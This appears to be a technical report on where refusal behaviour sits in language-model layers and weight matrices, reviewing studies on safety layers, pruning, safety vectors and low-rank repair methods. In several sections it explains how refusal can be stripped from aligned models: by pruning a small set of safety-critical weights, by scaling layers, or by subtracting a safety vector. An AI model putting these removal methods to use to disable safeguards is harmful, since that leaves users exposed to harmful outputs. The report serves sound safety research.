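# How safety behaviour is distributed across the layers of language models, and what that means for editing and merging them

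## Background on layers, safety training and weight editing

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, several billion numbers that are set during training. The model gets its knowledge and fluency from pretraining, a long first stage of training on general text. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant that follows instructions but declines harmful ones. In this report, "safety" mostly means declining harmful instructions.

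A model's weights are arranged in a stack of a few dozen layers, and researchers have tried to find out which layers refusal depends on. The answer matters to people who adapt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They retrain such models for medicine or law, edit the weights directly, or merge several models into one by arithmetic on their weights, and any of these operations can damage refusal. If refusal depended on only a few layers, they could leave those layers alone and change the rest.

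### What a layer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and carries that vector up through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Each part reads the stream through linear maps, computes something from what it has read, and adds the result back. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then

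h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything that the layers below have added, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, sets out. (These equations leave out a normalisation step, which rescales the stream before each part reads it.) After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into scores for the next token.

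Because each layer adds its output to the stream, whatever layer 10 writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A researcher searching for safety at layer 30 can therefore find something that layer 10 produced. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, since rotating the whole space, and the matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So researchers mostly look for directions in the stream, meaning fixed combinations of coordinates.

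The linear maps are the weight matrices. Much of the work on safety and layers uses the Llama and Qwen families, whose layers each have seven of these matrices.

| Matrix | Part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| q_proj | Attention | Turns the stream at the current token into a "query" |
| k_proj | Attention | Turns the stream at each token so far into a "key" |
| v_proj | Attention | Extracts the content to move from each of those tokens |
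| o_proj | Attention | Writes the moved content into the stream |
| gate_proj | MLP | Computes how far to open each hidden unit |
| up_proj | MLP | Computes the value that each hidden unit holds |
| down_proj | MLP | Writes the hidden units' output into the stream |

Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies the current token's query with every key, converts the products into proportions that sum to one, uses them to average the values and passes the average through o_proj. Several heads do this in parallel, each in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The MLP processes each token separately. It applies a nonlinear function to the output of gate_proj, multiplies the result by the output of up_proj and passes the product through down_proj. So only o_proj and down_proj write to the residual stream, while q_proj, k_proj, v_proj, gate_proj and up_proj read from it.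 A layer usually has these seven matrices, but older models have no gate and mixture-of-experts models have many MLPs in one layer.

### Refusal and how to count it

Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In preference training, which comes next, developers collect pairs of answers, judge which is better, and adjust the weights to make the better kind more likely. The common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation. Developers want the model to refuse harmful requests, such as help with a bomb, but still answer harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to blow up a balloon.

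Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe safety training as routing in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. In their account, the model already has internal representations of harmful content from pretraining, and safety training connects these to refusals instead of compliant answers. If this is right, safety training teaches the model little new about harm.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The easy way to measure it is to search replies for stock phrases. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list they compiled, such as "Sorry, I cannot". Guo and colleagues instead have a second language model judge each reply, and report the attack success rate, the share of replies to harmful requests that the judge finds unsafe. The two rates need not add up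 to 100%. For example, a model with badly damaged weights may produce gibberish. Phrase matching counts this as a lost refusal because it contains no apology, but a judge may well find nothing unsafe in it. Researchers who delete weights and see the refusal rate fall therefore have to rule out gibberish as the cause.

A high refusal rate is also easy to get by declining everything. Evaluators therefore measure over-refusal as well, the share of harmless requests that a model declines because they resemble harmful ones. Three test sets recur in this literature:

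- AdvBench contains plainly worded harmful instructions, which a model should refuse.
- XSTest, from *XSTest* (2023), checks whether a model refuses safe requests that look superficially like unsafe ones.
- OR-Bench has a toxic split, where refusal is correct, and a "Hard-1k" split of alarming-sounding but benign prompts, where refusal is an error.

*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) excludes the benign split of OR-Bench from its average refusal rate and reports it separately, so that a model cannot raise its safety score by refusing harmless questions.

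### Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on a new set of examples. In one setting of *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to protect refusal during fine-tuning, the examples are school mathematics problems with worked answers. None of them contains a harmful request, so the training error does not rise if the model loses its ability to refuse one. The updates also change the same matrices that refusal uses, and every example shows an assistant doing what the user asked.

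This explains why refusal can drift, but researchers disagree about why it seems to give way more readily than other abilities. Guo and colleagues sort the existing explanations into three. The first is gradient conflict. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, called its gradient, and some harmless examples happen to push against the weights' safety-relevant settings. The second is that aggressive optimiser settings move the weights further than the task requires. The third is curvature, or how sharply behaviour changes as the weights move. If refusal is very sensitive along a few directions in weight space, a small step along one of them can undo it while barely harming general knowledge.

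Guo and colleagues develop the curvature explanation. They propose that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm largely intact but disrupts the late computation that turns recognition into refusal. They accept that gradient conflict makes the damage worse, but argue that the damage can occur without it. Both explanations can be true, because a mild conflict does more damage where the curvature is high.

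### Adding and subtracting models

Two models with the same architecture have the same list of weights, so one can subtract the first from the second, number by number. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, trace the systematic use of such differences to work by Ilharco and colleagues, who named the difference between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained ancestor a "task vector". When the two models are a safety-aligned one and a counterpart without that alignment, the difference is a safety vector. An editor can then add it to a third model:

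edited weights = third model's weights + λ × (aligned weights − unaligned weights)

The number λ sets how much of the difference the editor adds, with λ = 1 adding all of it and λ = 0.5 adding half. A negative λ subtracts the difference, which should make the model less likely to refuse.

For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix has rows (4, 1) and (3, 4) in the aligned model and rows (1, 0) and (2, 1) in the unaligned one. The difference has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). If the same matrix in a third model has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), adding half the difference (λ = 0.5) gives rows (3.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Someone whose medical model has stopped refusing could repair it this way in seconds, without any training. A layer-wise edit uses the same formula with a separate λ for each layer, set to zero for layers that should stay unchanged. Model merging is similar, but it combines the differences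 or the full weights of several models.

Weight arithmetic requires all the models to share an architecture and, as Song and Zheng stress, a pretrained ancestor. A layer's hidden units can be reordered, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, without changing what the network computes. Two separately pretrained networks will have unrelated orderings, so adding their weights position by position mixes units with different functions. Fine-tuning models from a common ancestor preserves the ordering they share.

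Even then the sum is only approximate. A network is not linear in its weights, so adding two weight differences does not simply add two behaviours, and a large λ can damage abilities unrelated to refusal. The difference also includes everything that changed between the two models. If the unaligned counterpart is a raw pretrained model and the aligned one is a finished chat assistant, the "safety vector" includes the weight changes that taught the model to hold a conversation. A counterpart with the same instruction training but without the safety data gives a cleaner difference, though developers seldom release one.

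### Singular values and rank

A weight difference in a real model may have millions of entries per matrix, so researchers usually use singular value decomposition to tell whether it does many things or only a few. The decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece responds to one direction of the input and produces output along one direction, with a strength given by its singular value.

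The difference above, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), splits into two pieces. Multiply it by the input (1, 1) and the result is (4, 4), the same direction at four times the length. Multiply it by (1, −1) and the result is (2, −2), twice the length. The singular values are 4 and 2, and the pieces are the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which add up to the original. (Reading and writing directions coincide here because the example is symmetric. In general they differ.)

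The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so this one has rank 2. If an editor drops the weaker piece, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) remains. It has rank 1, because its output is always a multiple of (1, 1). The squared singular values show how much the editor has kept. They are 16 and 4, and their sum, 20, equals the sum of the squared entries of the original matrix, so the stronger piece holds 80% of the total. A matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has singular values 9 and 1, so its stronger piece holds about 99%. This matrix also has rank 2, but one direction accounts for nearly all of it. "Low-rank" in this literature usually has this looser sense, in which a few directions out of thousands hold most of the total.

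*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which uses the small model GPT-2 as its example, treats each MLP neuron as a rank-one reader and writer of the residual stream, meaning that it responds to one direction in the stream and adds another. An attention head also writes to the stream through a narrow subspace, so *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) describes the head's output as low-rank relative to the stream. Refusal could work in a similarly simple way, with a few weights that respond to a "harmful request" direction and add a "decline" direction. This possibility is a reason to look for low-rank safety components, but removing or moving one could still affect other behaviour, because the same direction may serve other purposes.

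### Three meanings of "where safety is"

Researchers who ask where a model's safety behaviour is located may be asking any of three questions, each of which requires different methods.

Researchers may want to know where harmfulness can be read from the activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. They record the residual stream at each layer for harmful and harmless prompts, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a successful probe shows the information is present at that layer, though the model may or may not use it. What the probe learns also depends on how the researchers sort the prompts. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the harmfulness of a request from the model's decision to refuse it, which differ when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless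 one.

A different question is which weights produce refusal, and answering it requires an intervention. A researcher can delete or alter some weights in an aligned model and see whether refusal disappears, which tests whether the model needs them. In weight transplantation, the researcher instead copies weights from the aligned model into a matched unaligned one and sees whether refusal appears, which tests whether those weights are enough. The two tests can give different answers because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for deleted weights, so weights that normally produce refusal may look unnecessary.

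Finally, comparing a model's weights before and after safety training shows which ones changed. This only takes subtraction, without running the model, but it measures the size of a change and not its effect on behaviour. A large change may affect tone or formatting rather than safety.

The three answers can differ widely. Suppose that pretraining has taught layer 8 of a model to recognise talk of weapons, and that safety training changes only layer 20, which now turns that recognition into a refusal. Probes will detect the weapons topic from layer 8 upwards. Deleting weights in either layer 8 or layer 20 will destroy the refusal. The weights before and after safety training will differ only in layer 20. There is therefore some truth in saying that safety "is in" layer 8, in layer 20, or in every layer from 8 upwards, but each claim would lead someone editing the model to do something different.

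Researchers have interpreted such measurements in three main ways. The first is that a band of adjacent middle layers matters most for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. The second is that every layer has a small safety component, concentrated in a few directions in some matrices and spread over more in others. The third is that the weights contain no separable safety component, because the same directions support both safety and general ability.

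## The view that safety sits in a band of middle layers

In *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) make the best-developed case that a band of middle layers is mainly responsible for telling malicious requests from ordinary ones. They call these the safety layers and locate them in four open-weight chat models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat, gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct.

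Li and colleagues start with the prompt template, the fixed text that software wraps around each user's question before the model processes it. Their template ends every prompt with "Response:", so the last token is always a colon. Before the first layer, the vector at that position is identical for a question about baking bread and a question about building a bomb. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the same position to choose the first word of its reply. The reply to the bread question starts with "Sure" and the reply to the bomb question starts with "I cannot", so the two vectors must diverge somewhere in between.

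### Measuring where the prompts come apart

Li and colleagues ran 100 ordinary queries and 100 malicious ones through each model and recorded the vector at the last position after each layer. They then drew 500 random pairs of ordinary queries, 500 pairs of malicious queries, and 500 pairs with one of each. At each layer they computed the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging over the 500 pairs of each kind gives a curve of similarity against depth for that kind.

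Cosines are awkward to compare because they do not change evenly with the angle. A fall from 1.00 to 0.98 means that the vectors have turned about 11 degrees apart, whereas a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 adds only about one degree. Li and colleagues therefore convert to angles before subtracting. Write n and n′ for two ordinary queries, m for a malicious one, and v_k(n) for the last-position vector of query n after layer k. Then

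gap(k) = average over the draws of [ ∠(v_k(n), v_k(m)) − ∠(v_k(n), v_k(n′)) ]

∠(a, b) = arccos( a·b / (|a| |b|) )

(The paper writes the subtraction in the opposite order, which only changes the sign.) The ordinary pair is a baseline. The representations of any two queries with different meanings move apart through the layers, and the subtraction removes that effect, leaving the extra separation that appears when one query is malicious.

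In all four models, the gap is close to zero in the first few layers, starts to widen below or around the middle, widens faster, and then levels off. Pairs of malicious queries show little separation, which fits with these models opening nearly all their refusals with the same few words. The curves changed only slightly when Li and colleagues replaced the template with each model's own chat format. The base models they could test, which had no safety training, showed no gap.

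Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation*, later repeated the analysis on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took ordinary queries from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and malicious ones from prompts used in jailbreak attacks, and again drew 500 pairs of each kind. As before, the gap was near zero in the earliest layers, rose steeply from the middle layers and then held steady. So the curve also appears with a second team's prompts and in two model families that Li and colleagues did not test. But Zhang and colleagues give no layer ranges and did not scale any weights, so the evidence for the exact bands still comes from Li and colleagues' search.

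### Finding the edges by scaling weights

Li and colleagues use the curve for a first guess at the band, then refine it by changing the weights. The curve alone is not precise enough, because an angle discards most of the information in a vector of thousands of numbers, and averaging over 500 pairs blurs the point at which the gap opens.

Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a constant α slightly above 1 makes the layer write more strongly into the residual stream, and a constant below 1 weakens it. The output changes by more than α because several scaled matrices act in sequence. In attention, content passes through v_proj and then o_proj, so an α of 1.2 multiplies the output by 1.44, not counting the effect of larger query-key products on where attention goes. In a gated MLP, three matrices multiply together, so the factor is roughly 1.7. This may be why α has to stay close to 1. When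 Li and colleagues scaled layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B by 1.5 and asked how to kill time, the model wrote that it was looking for a way to shoot a smile, and then repeated itself.

Scaling the same layers by a factor of 1.2 reduced the number of malicious queries that Llama-3-8B answered from 29 to 9. This is causal evidence that weights in these layers influence refusal, but it doesn't show where the band begins, because scaling layers 6 to 12 also reduced the count to 9. A well-aligned model answers so few malicious queries that the count has little room to fall.

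Li and colleagues used over-refusal as a more sensitive measure. They compiled 721 harmless queries that contain alarming verbs, such as "how to kill the process", and counted how many each scaled model refused. They needed only the first 4 to 8 tokens of each reply, because these models refuse right away. The search starts with the layer range that the curve suggests, moves the top boundary until refusals peak while the bottom stays fixed, then fixes the top and moves the bottom. For Llama-2-7b-chat, with α above 1, the counts were as follows:

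| Moving the top layer | Refusals | Moving the bottom layer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| **9–14** | **237** | **6–14** | **297** |
| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

Refusals peak when the range ends at layer 14. With that end fixed, they peak when the range begins at layer 6, so the band is layers 6 to 14, counting from zero.

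When α is below 1, the search looks for the range of layers that gives the fewest refusals. Li and colleagues ran it on Phi-3-mini with α = 0.8. Refusals were lowest, at 149, for layers 11 to 15, and rose to 181 when they added layer 16 or 177 when they added layer 10. When they repeated the search with α = 1.2, refusals were highest for the same layers, at 368 compared with a baseline of 270. This is the best evidence in the paper for the search, because general damage to the model might explain a fall in refusals, but not why weakening and strengthening the weights have opposite effects that are both largest for the same layers.

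To choose α, they moved it away from 1 in steps of 0.05 until the refusal counts for neighbouring ranges had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. At 1.05 the counts hardly differed. Extending the scaled range in Llama-2 from layers 9–13 to 9–16, one layer at a time, gave 185, 184, 183 and 187 refusals, which are too similar to locate an edge. Choosing α this way ensures that the counts vary, but only the repeat on Phi-3-mini tests whether the edges stay in the same place at another value of α that clearly has an effect.

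The next table gives all four bands. A "lead" is the difference in refusals between the chosen edge and the next-best edge that Li and colleagues tried.

| Model | Layers in the model | Band | Lead at the top edge | Lead at the bottom edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 11 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 10 | 29 |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 25 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini (α = 0.8) | 32 | 11–15 | 32 | 14 |

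"Middle" is a loose description, since in Llama-3-8B the band starts about a fifth of the way up and ends before the halfway point. Some edges also depend on a difference of only a few queries. Gemma's band begins at layer 6 because scaling layers 6 to 11 produced 407 refusals, while scaling layers 5 to 11 produced 404. Another sample of 721 queries could easily reverse that difference. It seems safer to treat the edges of each band as accurate to within a layer or two.

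### A three-stage account of depth

Li and colleagues divide the layers of an aligned model into three stages. In their account, the layers below the band take a preliminary reading of the sentence, the band detects whether it is malicious, and the layers above analyse its meaning.

Part of the evidence comes from maps of attention scores in Llama-2-7b-chat and Phi-3-mini, for short questions such as "How to rob a bank" and "Who is the president of America". Below the band, attention goes mostly to grammatical words such as "how" and "the". Within the band, attention shifts towards words that carry the meaning, and above the band it settles on the key phrases. The similarity curves are consistent with this, since the angle between two ordinary queries starts to vary much with their content only above the band.

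They also copied layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the base model, Llama-3-8B, and asked the hybrid 100 malicious questions. It showed no tendency to refuse, but it wrote better answers than the base model. GPT-4o graded the answers for coherence and detail from 1 to 5, and the hybrid averaged 3.19, against 1.88 for the base model. When they instead copied the lower half, which includes the safety layers, the average was 2.03.

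The first transplant is good evidence that the upper half of the aligned model cannot produce refusal without the lower half. The second could have tested whether the safety layers and those below them are enough for refusal. If they are, the hybrid with the aligned lower half should have started to refuse. Li and colleagues report that hybrid's writing quality but not its refusal rate, so we don't know whether it did.

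The order of the stages is also odd, since a model would have to judge a request before understanding it. Perhaps the judgement is shallow and relies on alarming words, which would help explain why "kill the process" triggers it. Alternatively, the third stage may be mislabelled. GPT-4o graded written answers, so the upper layers may be composing replies rather than working out what questions mean. The second reading fits better with Guo and colleagues' account of refusal as a late computation that acts on an earlier recognition of harm. The attention maps do not distinguish between these readings, because they show which tokens a layer draws on but not what it computes from them.

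### Is over-refusal a fair proxy for safety?

Over-refusal is a side effect of safety training, so it is reasonable to expect the two to depend on some of the same weights. Zhang and colleagues give this more support. In all three of their models, prompts of the over-refused kind have last-position vectors closer to those of malicious prompts than ordinary prompts do. They also trained classifiers to separate ordinary from malicious prompts by their activations, and these tended to label over-refused prompts as malicious. If such prompts sit near the boundary, strengthening whatever pushes malicious prompts towards refusal should tip more of them over. (For the classifier test, Zhang and colleagues chose alarming prompts that the models had in fact refused, so some of the resemblance may come from the refusal itself.)

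Li and colleagues define safety layers by their role in *distinguishing* malicious queries from ordinary ones, but locate them by counting failures to distinguish. If one layer were very good at telling killing a process from killing a person, amplifying it should reduce over-refusal, and the search would then leave it out of the band. The search favours layers that make the model more ready to refuse anything that sounds alarming.

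In Llama-3-8B, adding layer 6 to the scaled range 7–12 raised refusals of harmless queries from 283 to 371, or from 39% to 51% of the set, but the number of malicious queries answered stayed at 9. On these numbers, layer 6 belongs to the band because amplifying it makes the model refuse more harmless queries. Amplifying it may also make the model safer, but the count of malicious queries answered was too low to show this. A harder set of malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks, would have made an improvement easier to detect. Li and colleagues also give no refusal counts for plainly innocuous questions under scaling, so their test could not distinguish a safety layer from a layer that makes the model refuse everything.

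### Could the search return anything but a band?

Li and colleagues scaled only unbroken runs of layers. A 32-layer model has 528 such runs, but they report only ten for Llama-2, all of which contain layers 9 to 12. They never scaled layers 20 to 28 on their own, for example, so nobody knows whether that would have raised refusals just as much. They say that layers above the band may affect safety somewhat but showed no notable trend in the search. However, the search went no higher than layer 17 in any model, and no higher than layer 14 in Llama-3-8B.

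Their rule for deciding which layers belong to the band also has a problem. A layer belongs if adding it to the scaled range increases over-refusal. If over-refusal falls, they reason, the layer has diluted the safety-related weights and lies outside the band. In Llama-3-8B, adding layer 11 to the range 7–10 lowered refusals from 272 to 241, and adding layer 7 to the range 8–12 lowered them from 334 to 283. Both layers are in the final band only because adding the next layer out raised the count again. A band with holes at 7 and 11 would fit these numbers at least as well. Alternatively, the effect of scaling a layer may depend on which other layers are scaled with it, in which case no layer has a fixed contribution to measure.

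The idea of dilution is also doubtful, because scaling a layer unrelated to refusal should barely change the number of refusals. In Llama-2, refusals fell by 108 when layer 5 was added to the scaled range. Either layer 5 affects refusal and amplifying it makes the model refuse less, or amplifying such an early layer garbled the text, which a check of the first few tokens would count as an answer.

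The search has to be restricted somehow, since there are about 3.4 million ways to choose seven layers out of 32. But scaling one layer at a time would take only 32 runs and would show whether the band stands out from the layers around it. As evidence that the band is continuous, Li and colleagues report that freezing scattered layers inside it during fine-tuning protected refusal less well than freezing the whole band. But one would expect less protection from freezing fewer of the relevant layers. They also acknowledge that concurrent work by Wei Zhao and others, which identified "safety layers" by pruning, gave entirely different ranges for Llama-2.

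### What an angular gap shows about weights

The gap describes activations rather than weights, so the layers where it grows fastest are not necessarily the ones that detect malice. Suppose the stream is (4, 0) for every ordinary query and (4, 3) for a malicious one, which makes the gap about 37 degrees. If a layer adds (−2, 0) to both, the vectors become (2, 0) and (2, 3), and the gap grows to about 56 degrees. The curve rises at this layer even though the layer made the same change to both queries. Where the curve is level, layers may still be turning the distinction into a refusal without increasing the angle.

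The analysis also covers only the last position. An MLP in layer 3 could detect danger at the token "bomb", several tokens earlier, and attention in layer 8 could carry this information to the final colon. The gap would then appear at layer 8, even though the danger was detected at layer 3.

Li and colleagues consider another objection, that the gap merely reflects a difference between two distributions of prompts. They reply that such a difference would show up in the earliest layers, where they find none, and that base models have no gap either. The first reply is weak because, by their own account of the template, the last-position vector starts out identical for all prompts, so any difference can appear there only after attention has carried it over. The base-model result is stronger, since it suggests that wording alone does not produce the gap. A useful control would compare two harmless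 categories, such as recipes and arithmetic, in an aligned model. If these also separated in the middle layers, that would suggest the gap marks the depth at which a model determines what kind of reply to give, rather than safety specifically. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a comparison.

Even a gap found only with malicious prompts could reflect either the harmfulness of a request or the decision to refuse it, which Zhao and colleagues separate. The two nearly always coincide here, because aligned models refuse almost all the malicious queries and the last-position vector is used to produce the first word of the reply. Over-refused prompts are an exception, since the model refuses them although they are harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that these prompts lie close to malicious ones, which suggests that the vectors follow the model's treatment of a prompt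 more than its actual harm. This does not show whether the model has misclassified the prompt as harmful or has only prepared the same opening words. To find out, researchers would also need to test malicious prompts that the model answers and see which side of the gap they fall on.

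## The view that every layer holds a small safety component, denser in some matrices than in others

Li and colleagues scaled whole layers, so they could not identify which weights inside a layer mattered. A single layer of Llama-3-8B has over 200 million weights, and most of them probably have no special connection with refusal. Researchers who examine the matrices within layers tend to describe safety as a small component in every layer that is denser, meaning concentrated in fewer directions, in some matrices than in others.

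### Separating refusal from general ability

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusal depends on in Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat. These weights are hard to isolate because refusing also takes ordinary ability. To decline a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to parse the request, recognise fraud as illegal and write a grammatical sentence. A search for weights that matter to refusals will therefore turn up many that the model also needs for other tasks.

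To separate safety from general ability, Wei and colleagues gave each weight two scores. One estimates how much the model's refusals of AdvBench prompts depend on the weight, and the other estimates how much ordinary answers to harmless instructions depend on it. They counted a weight as safety-critical if it ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. (They call single weights "neurons", a word that usually means a whole hidden unit.) Similarly, they found the directions that carry most of a matrix's output during refusals, then kept only the part at right angles to those that carry most of its output during ordinary answers.

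The safety-critical portion was small: about 3% of the weights or, when Wei and colleagues worked with directions, about 2.5% of the rank, which is fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions. Without the safety-critical weights, the models answered over 90% of harmful prompts, having answered none before. Wei and colleagues describe general ability as largely unaffected, meaning that average accuracy on seven reasoning and question-answering tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact 7B model. This description is generous, because guessing would score about 0.36 (three of the tests offer two choices and the other four usually offer four), so a fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove more than a third of the model's margin over guessing. The results for directions are cleaner, with accuracy in one case staying at 0.58 while the attack success rate in normal use rose to 0.71.

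Accuracy depends heavily on the separation step. When Wei and colleagues skipped it and removed the weights that scored highest for refusals alone, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the top refusal direction lowered it to 0.38. The model without its highest-scoring weights also stopped refusing, but Wei and colleagues detect refusals by matching phrases, so it may only have been producing gibberish.

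The refusal scores also predict which weights general tasks can spare. Removing 10% of the 7B model's weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5, whereas removing the weights with the lowest refusal scores left it largely stable. So a weight's importance to refusals seems to be mostly its importance to language in general, and the safety-critical 3% is what remains after subtracting a large overlap. (Some researchers doubt that any such subtraction can isolate safety.)

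Wei and colleagues rank the weights within each row of each matrix and take the same top percentage from every row, so every matrix in every layer supplies candidates. Only the number of candidates left after the subtraction can vary. Li and colleagues' search had the opposite limitation, since it could only return an unbroken band of layers. Wei and colleagues' results show that refusal depends on a small set of weights scattered through the model, but they do not show that each layer's portion of that set matters.

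Some evidence suggests that using every layer can be worse than using a few. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) describes a way to build a safety subspace from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a layer's activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. In a 26-layer model, a subspace built from layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 led to 96.8% safe replies after training, compared with 92.4% for one built from all 26. The paper explains that layers without safety-relevant information add noise. It also finds that safe and unsafe examples barely separate in the activations of layers 0 to 6. But the best-performing set includes layer 5, so a layer can apparently be useful even when its activations barely separate safe from unsafe examples.

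### Attention matrices compared with MLP matrices

Wei and colleagues also measured how much the safety and utility weights overlap in each matrix. They took the top 5% of weights for refusals and the top 5% for ordinary answers, then divided the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has five weights and they share three, there are seven different weights in total, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. In Llama2-7B-chat, the overlap was lower in MLP matrices than in attention matrices. The top 100 directions for refusals and the top 100 for ordinary answers also overlapped less in MLP matrices.

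A low overlap means that the MLP weights most important to refusals are less often the ones most important to everything else, not that the MLPs contribute more to refusal. *LLM-VA* (2026) measures contribution more directly, by scoring how much the attention and MLP parts of several models contribute to safety-related decisions. It finds similar distributions for both, with higher scores in later layers. The two results are compatible, since attention and MLPs could contribute equally to refusal while attention relies more on weights that the model also uses for other things.

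*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) suggests why the safety component might be denser in some matrices than in others. It proposes that attention detects that a request is harmful and the MLPs write the refusal, mostly in late layers and at the start of the answer. Post-training strengthens the writing but does not systematically make harmfulness easier to read from the activations. Restoring the outputs of later MLPs after interfering with attention removed part of the effect, so some of attention's influence on refusal must pass through those MLPs. Detecting that a text is about fraud is part of understanding it, so a model probably uses the same attention weights for harmless text about fraud, whereas writing a refusal is a more specialised task.

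Two other results from Wei and colleagues fit this account. They trained probes on the 1,024 attention heads of the 7B model, and the probes on more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads with the most accurate probes damaged refusal less, for the same loss of general accuracy, than removing the separated weights did. Many heads may detect harm without producing the refusal. They also found much the same pattern when they calculated the refusal scores from only the opening words of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", as expected if the MLPs contribute to refusal mostly at the start of the answer.

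### How LSSF measures density

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion (*LSSF*), a method for repairing fine-tuned models by adding back only part of a safety vector. Their measure of how many directions each matrix needs sets the size of that part separately for each matrix.

Zhou and colleagues put 128 harmful queries to the aligned model and collect its refusals. They run these texts through the model and record what enters each weight matrix W. If the columns of X are the recorded inputs, the outputs are

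Z = W X

with one row for each output coordinate and one column for each input. They then subtract each column's mean μ_j and divide by its standard deviation s_j:

z̃_ij = (z_ij − μ_j) / s_j

This stops a text from counting for more just because it produces larger activations. A singular value decomposition of the normalised outputs gives a list of output directions u_1, u_2, …, u_n, with singular values σ_1, σ_2, …, σ_n in descending order. The share of the total that lies along direction i is

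p_i = σ_i² / (σ_1² + … + σ_n²)

These shares are like the 80% and 20% of the two-by-two example with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). The obvious rule would be to keep adding directions until their shares exceed some threshold, such as 90%. Since the sum of squares is often called energy, this is an energy rule. Zhou and colleagues use entropy instead, a quantity from information theory that is low when one share is close to 1 and high when many shares are equal. They calculate the entropy of the first r directions,

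H_r = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_r log p_r)

and keep the smallest r for which

H_r / H_n > η

Here H_n is the entropy of all n directions and η is a threshold between 0 and 1. The retained directions define a projection matrix

P = u_1u_1ᵀ + … + u_ru_rᵀ

Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part that lies along the r directions and discards the rest. In the two-by-two example, keeping only the direction (1, 1) makes P the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, ½). Multiplying the original matrix by this P gives rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), the stronger of its two pieces. In LSSF, the directions come from the aligned model's outputs during refusals, and P multiplies the safety vector. (Zhou and colleagues also give extra weight to the directions with larger singular values.)

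A matrix that reaches the threshold with few directions has a high encoding density. Doubling every singular value would leave all the shares, and therefore r, unchanged, so the entropy reflects only the relative size of the singular values, although Zhou and colleagues say it also reflects their absolute size. The measure therefore describes how a matrix's output is distributed over directions, but does not show how much the matrix contributes to refusal.

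In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, density differed between layers and between matrices in the same layer. With η = 0.9, the proportions of rank that q_proj and v_proj retained in layer 15 differed by more than 30% (presumably percentage points), and q_proj was denser. The densest matrix was q_proj in shallow layers and o_proj in deep layers.

### A dominant direction adds little entropy

Under the entropy rule, a direction that holds nearly all the energy can contribute less to the total than one that holds very little. Each direction contributes −p log p, where p is its share of the energy, and this value is small when p is close to either 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, a direction that holds 97% of the energy contributes 0.030, while one that holds 1% contributes 0.046.

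As an invented example, not one from Zhou and colleagues, suppose that a matrix has 31 directions, one with a share of 0.97 and thirty with a share of 0.001 each. Each small direction contributes 0.0069 to the entropy, so the thirty contribute 0.207 of the total of 0.237. With η = 0.5, the retained directions need a combined entropy above 0.118. The dominant direction and twelve small ones reach only 0.112, so the entropy rule keeps a thirteenth small one, for a total of 14 directions. An energy rule with the same threshold keeps only the dominant direction. If all 31 shares were equal, both rules would keep 16 directions.

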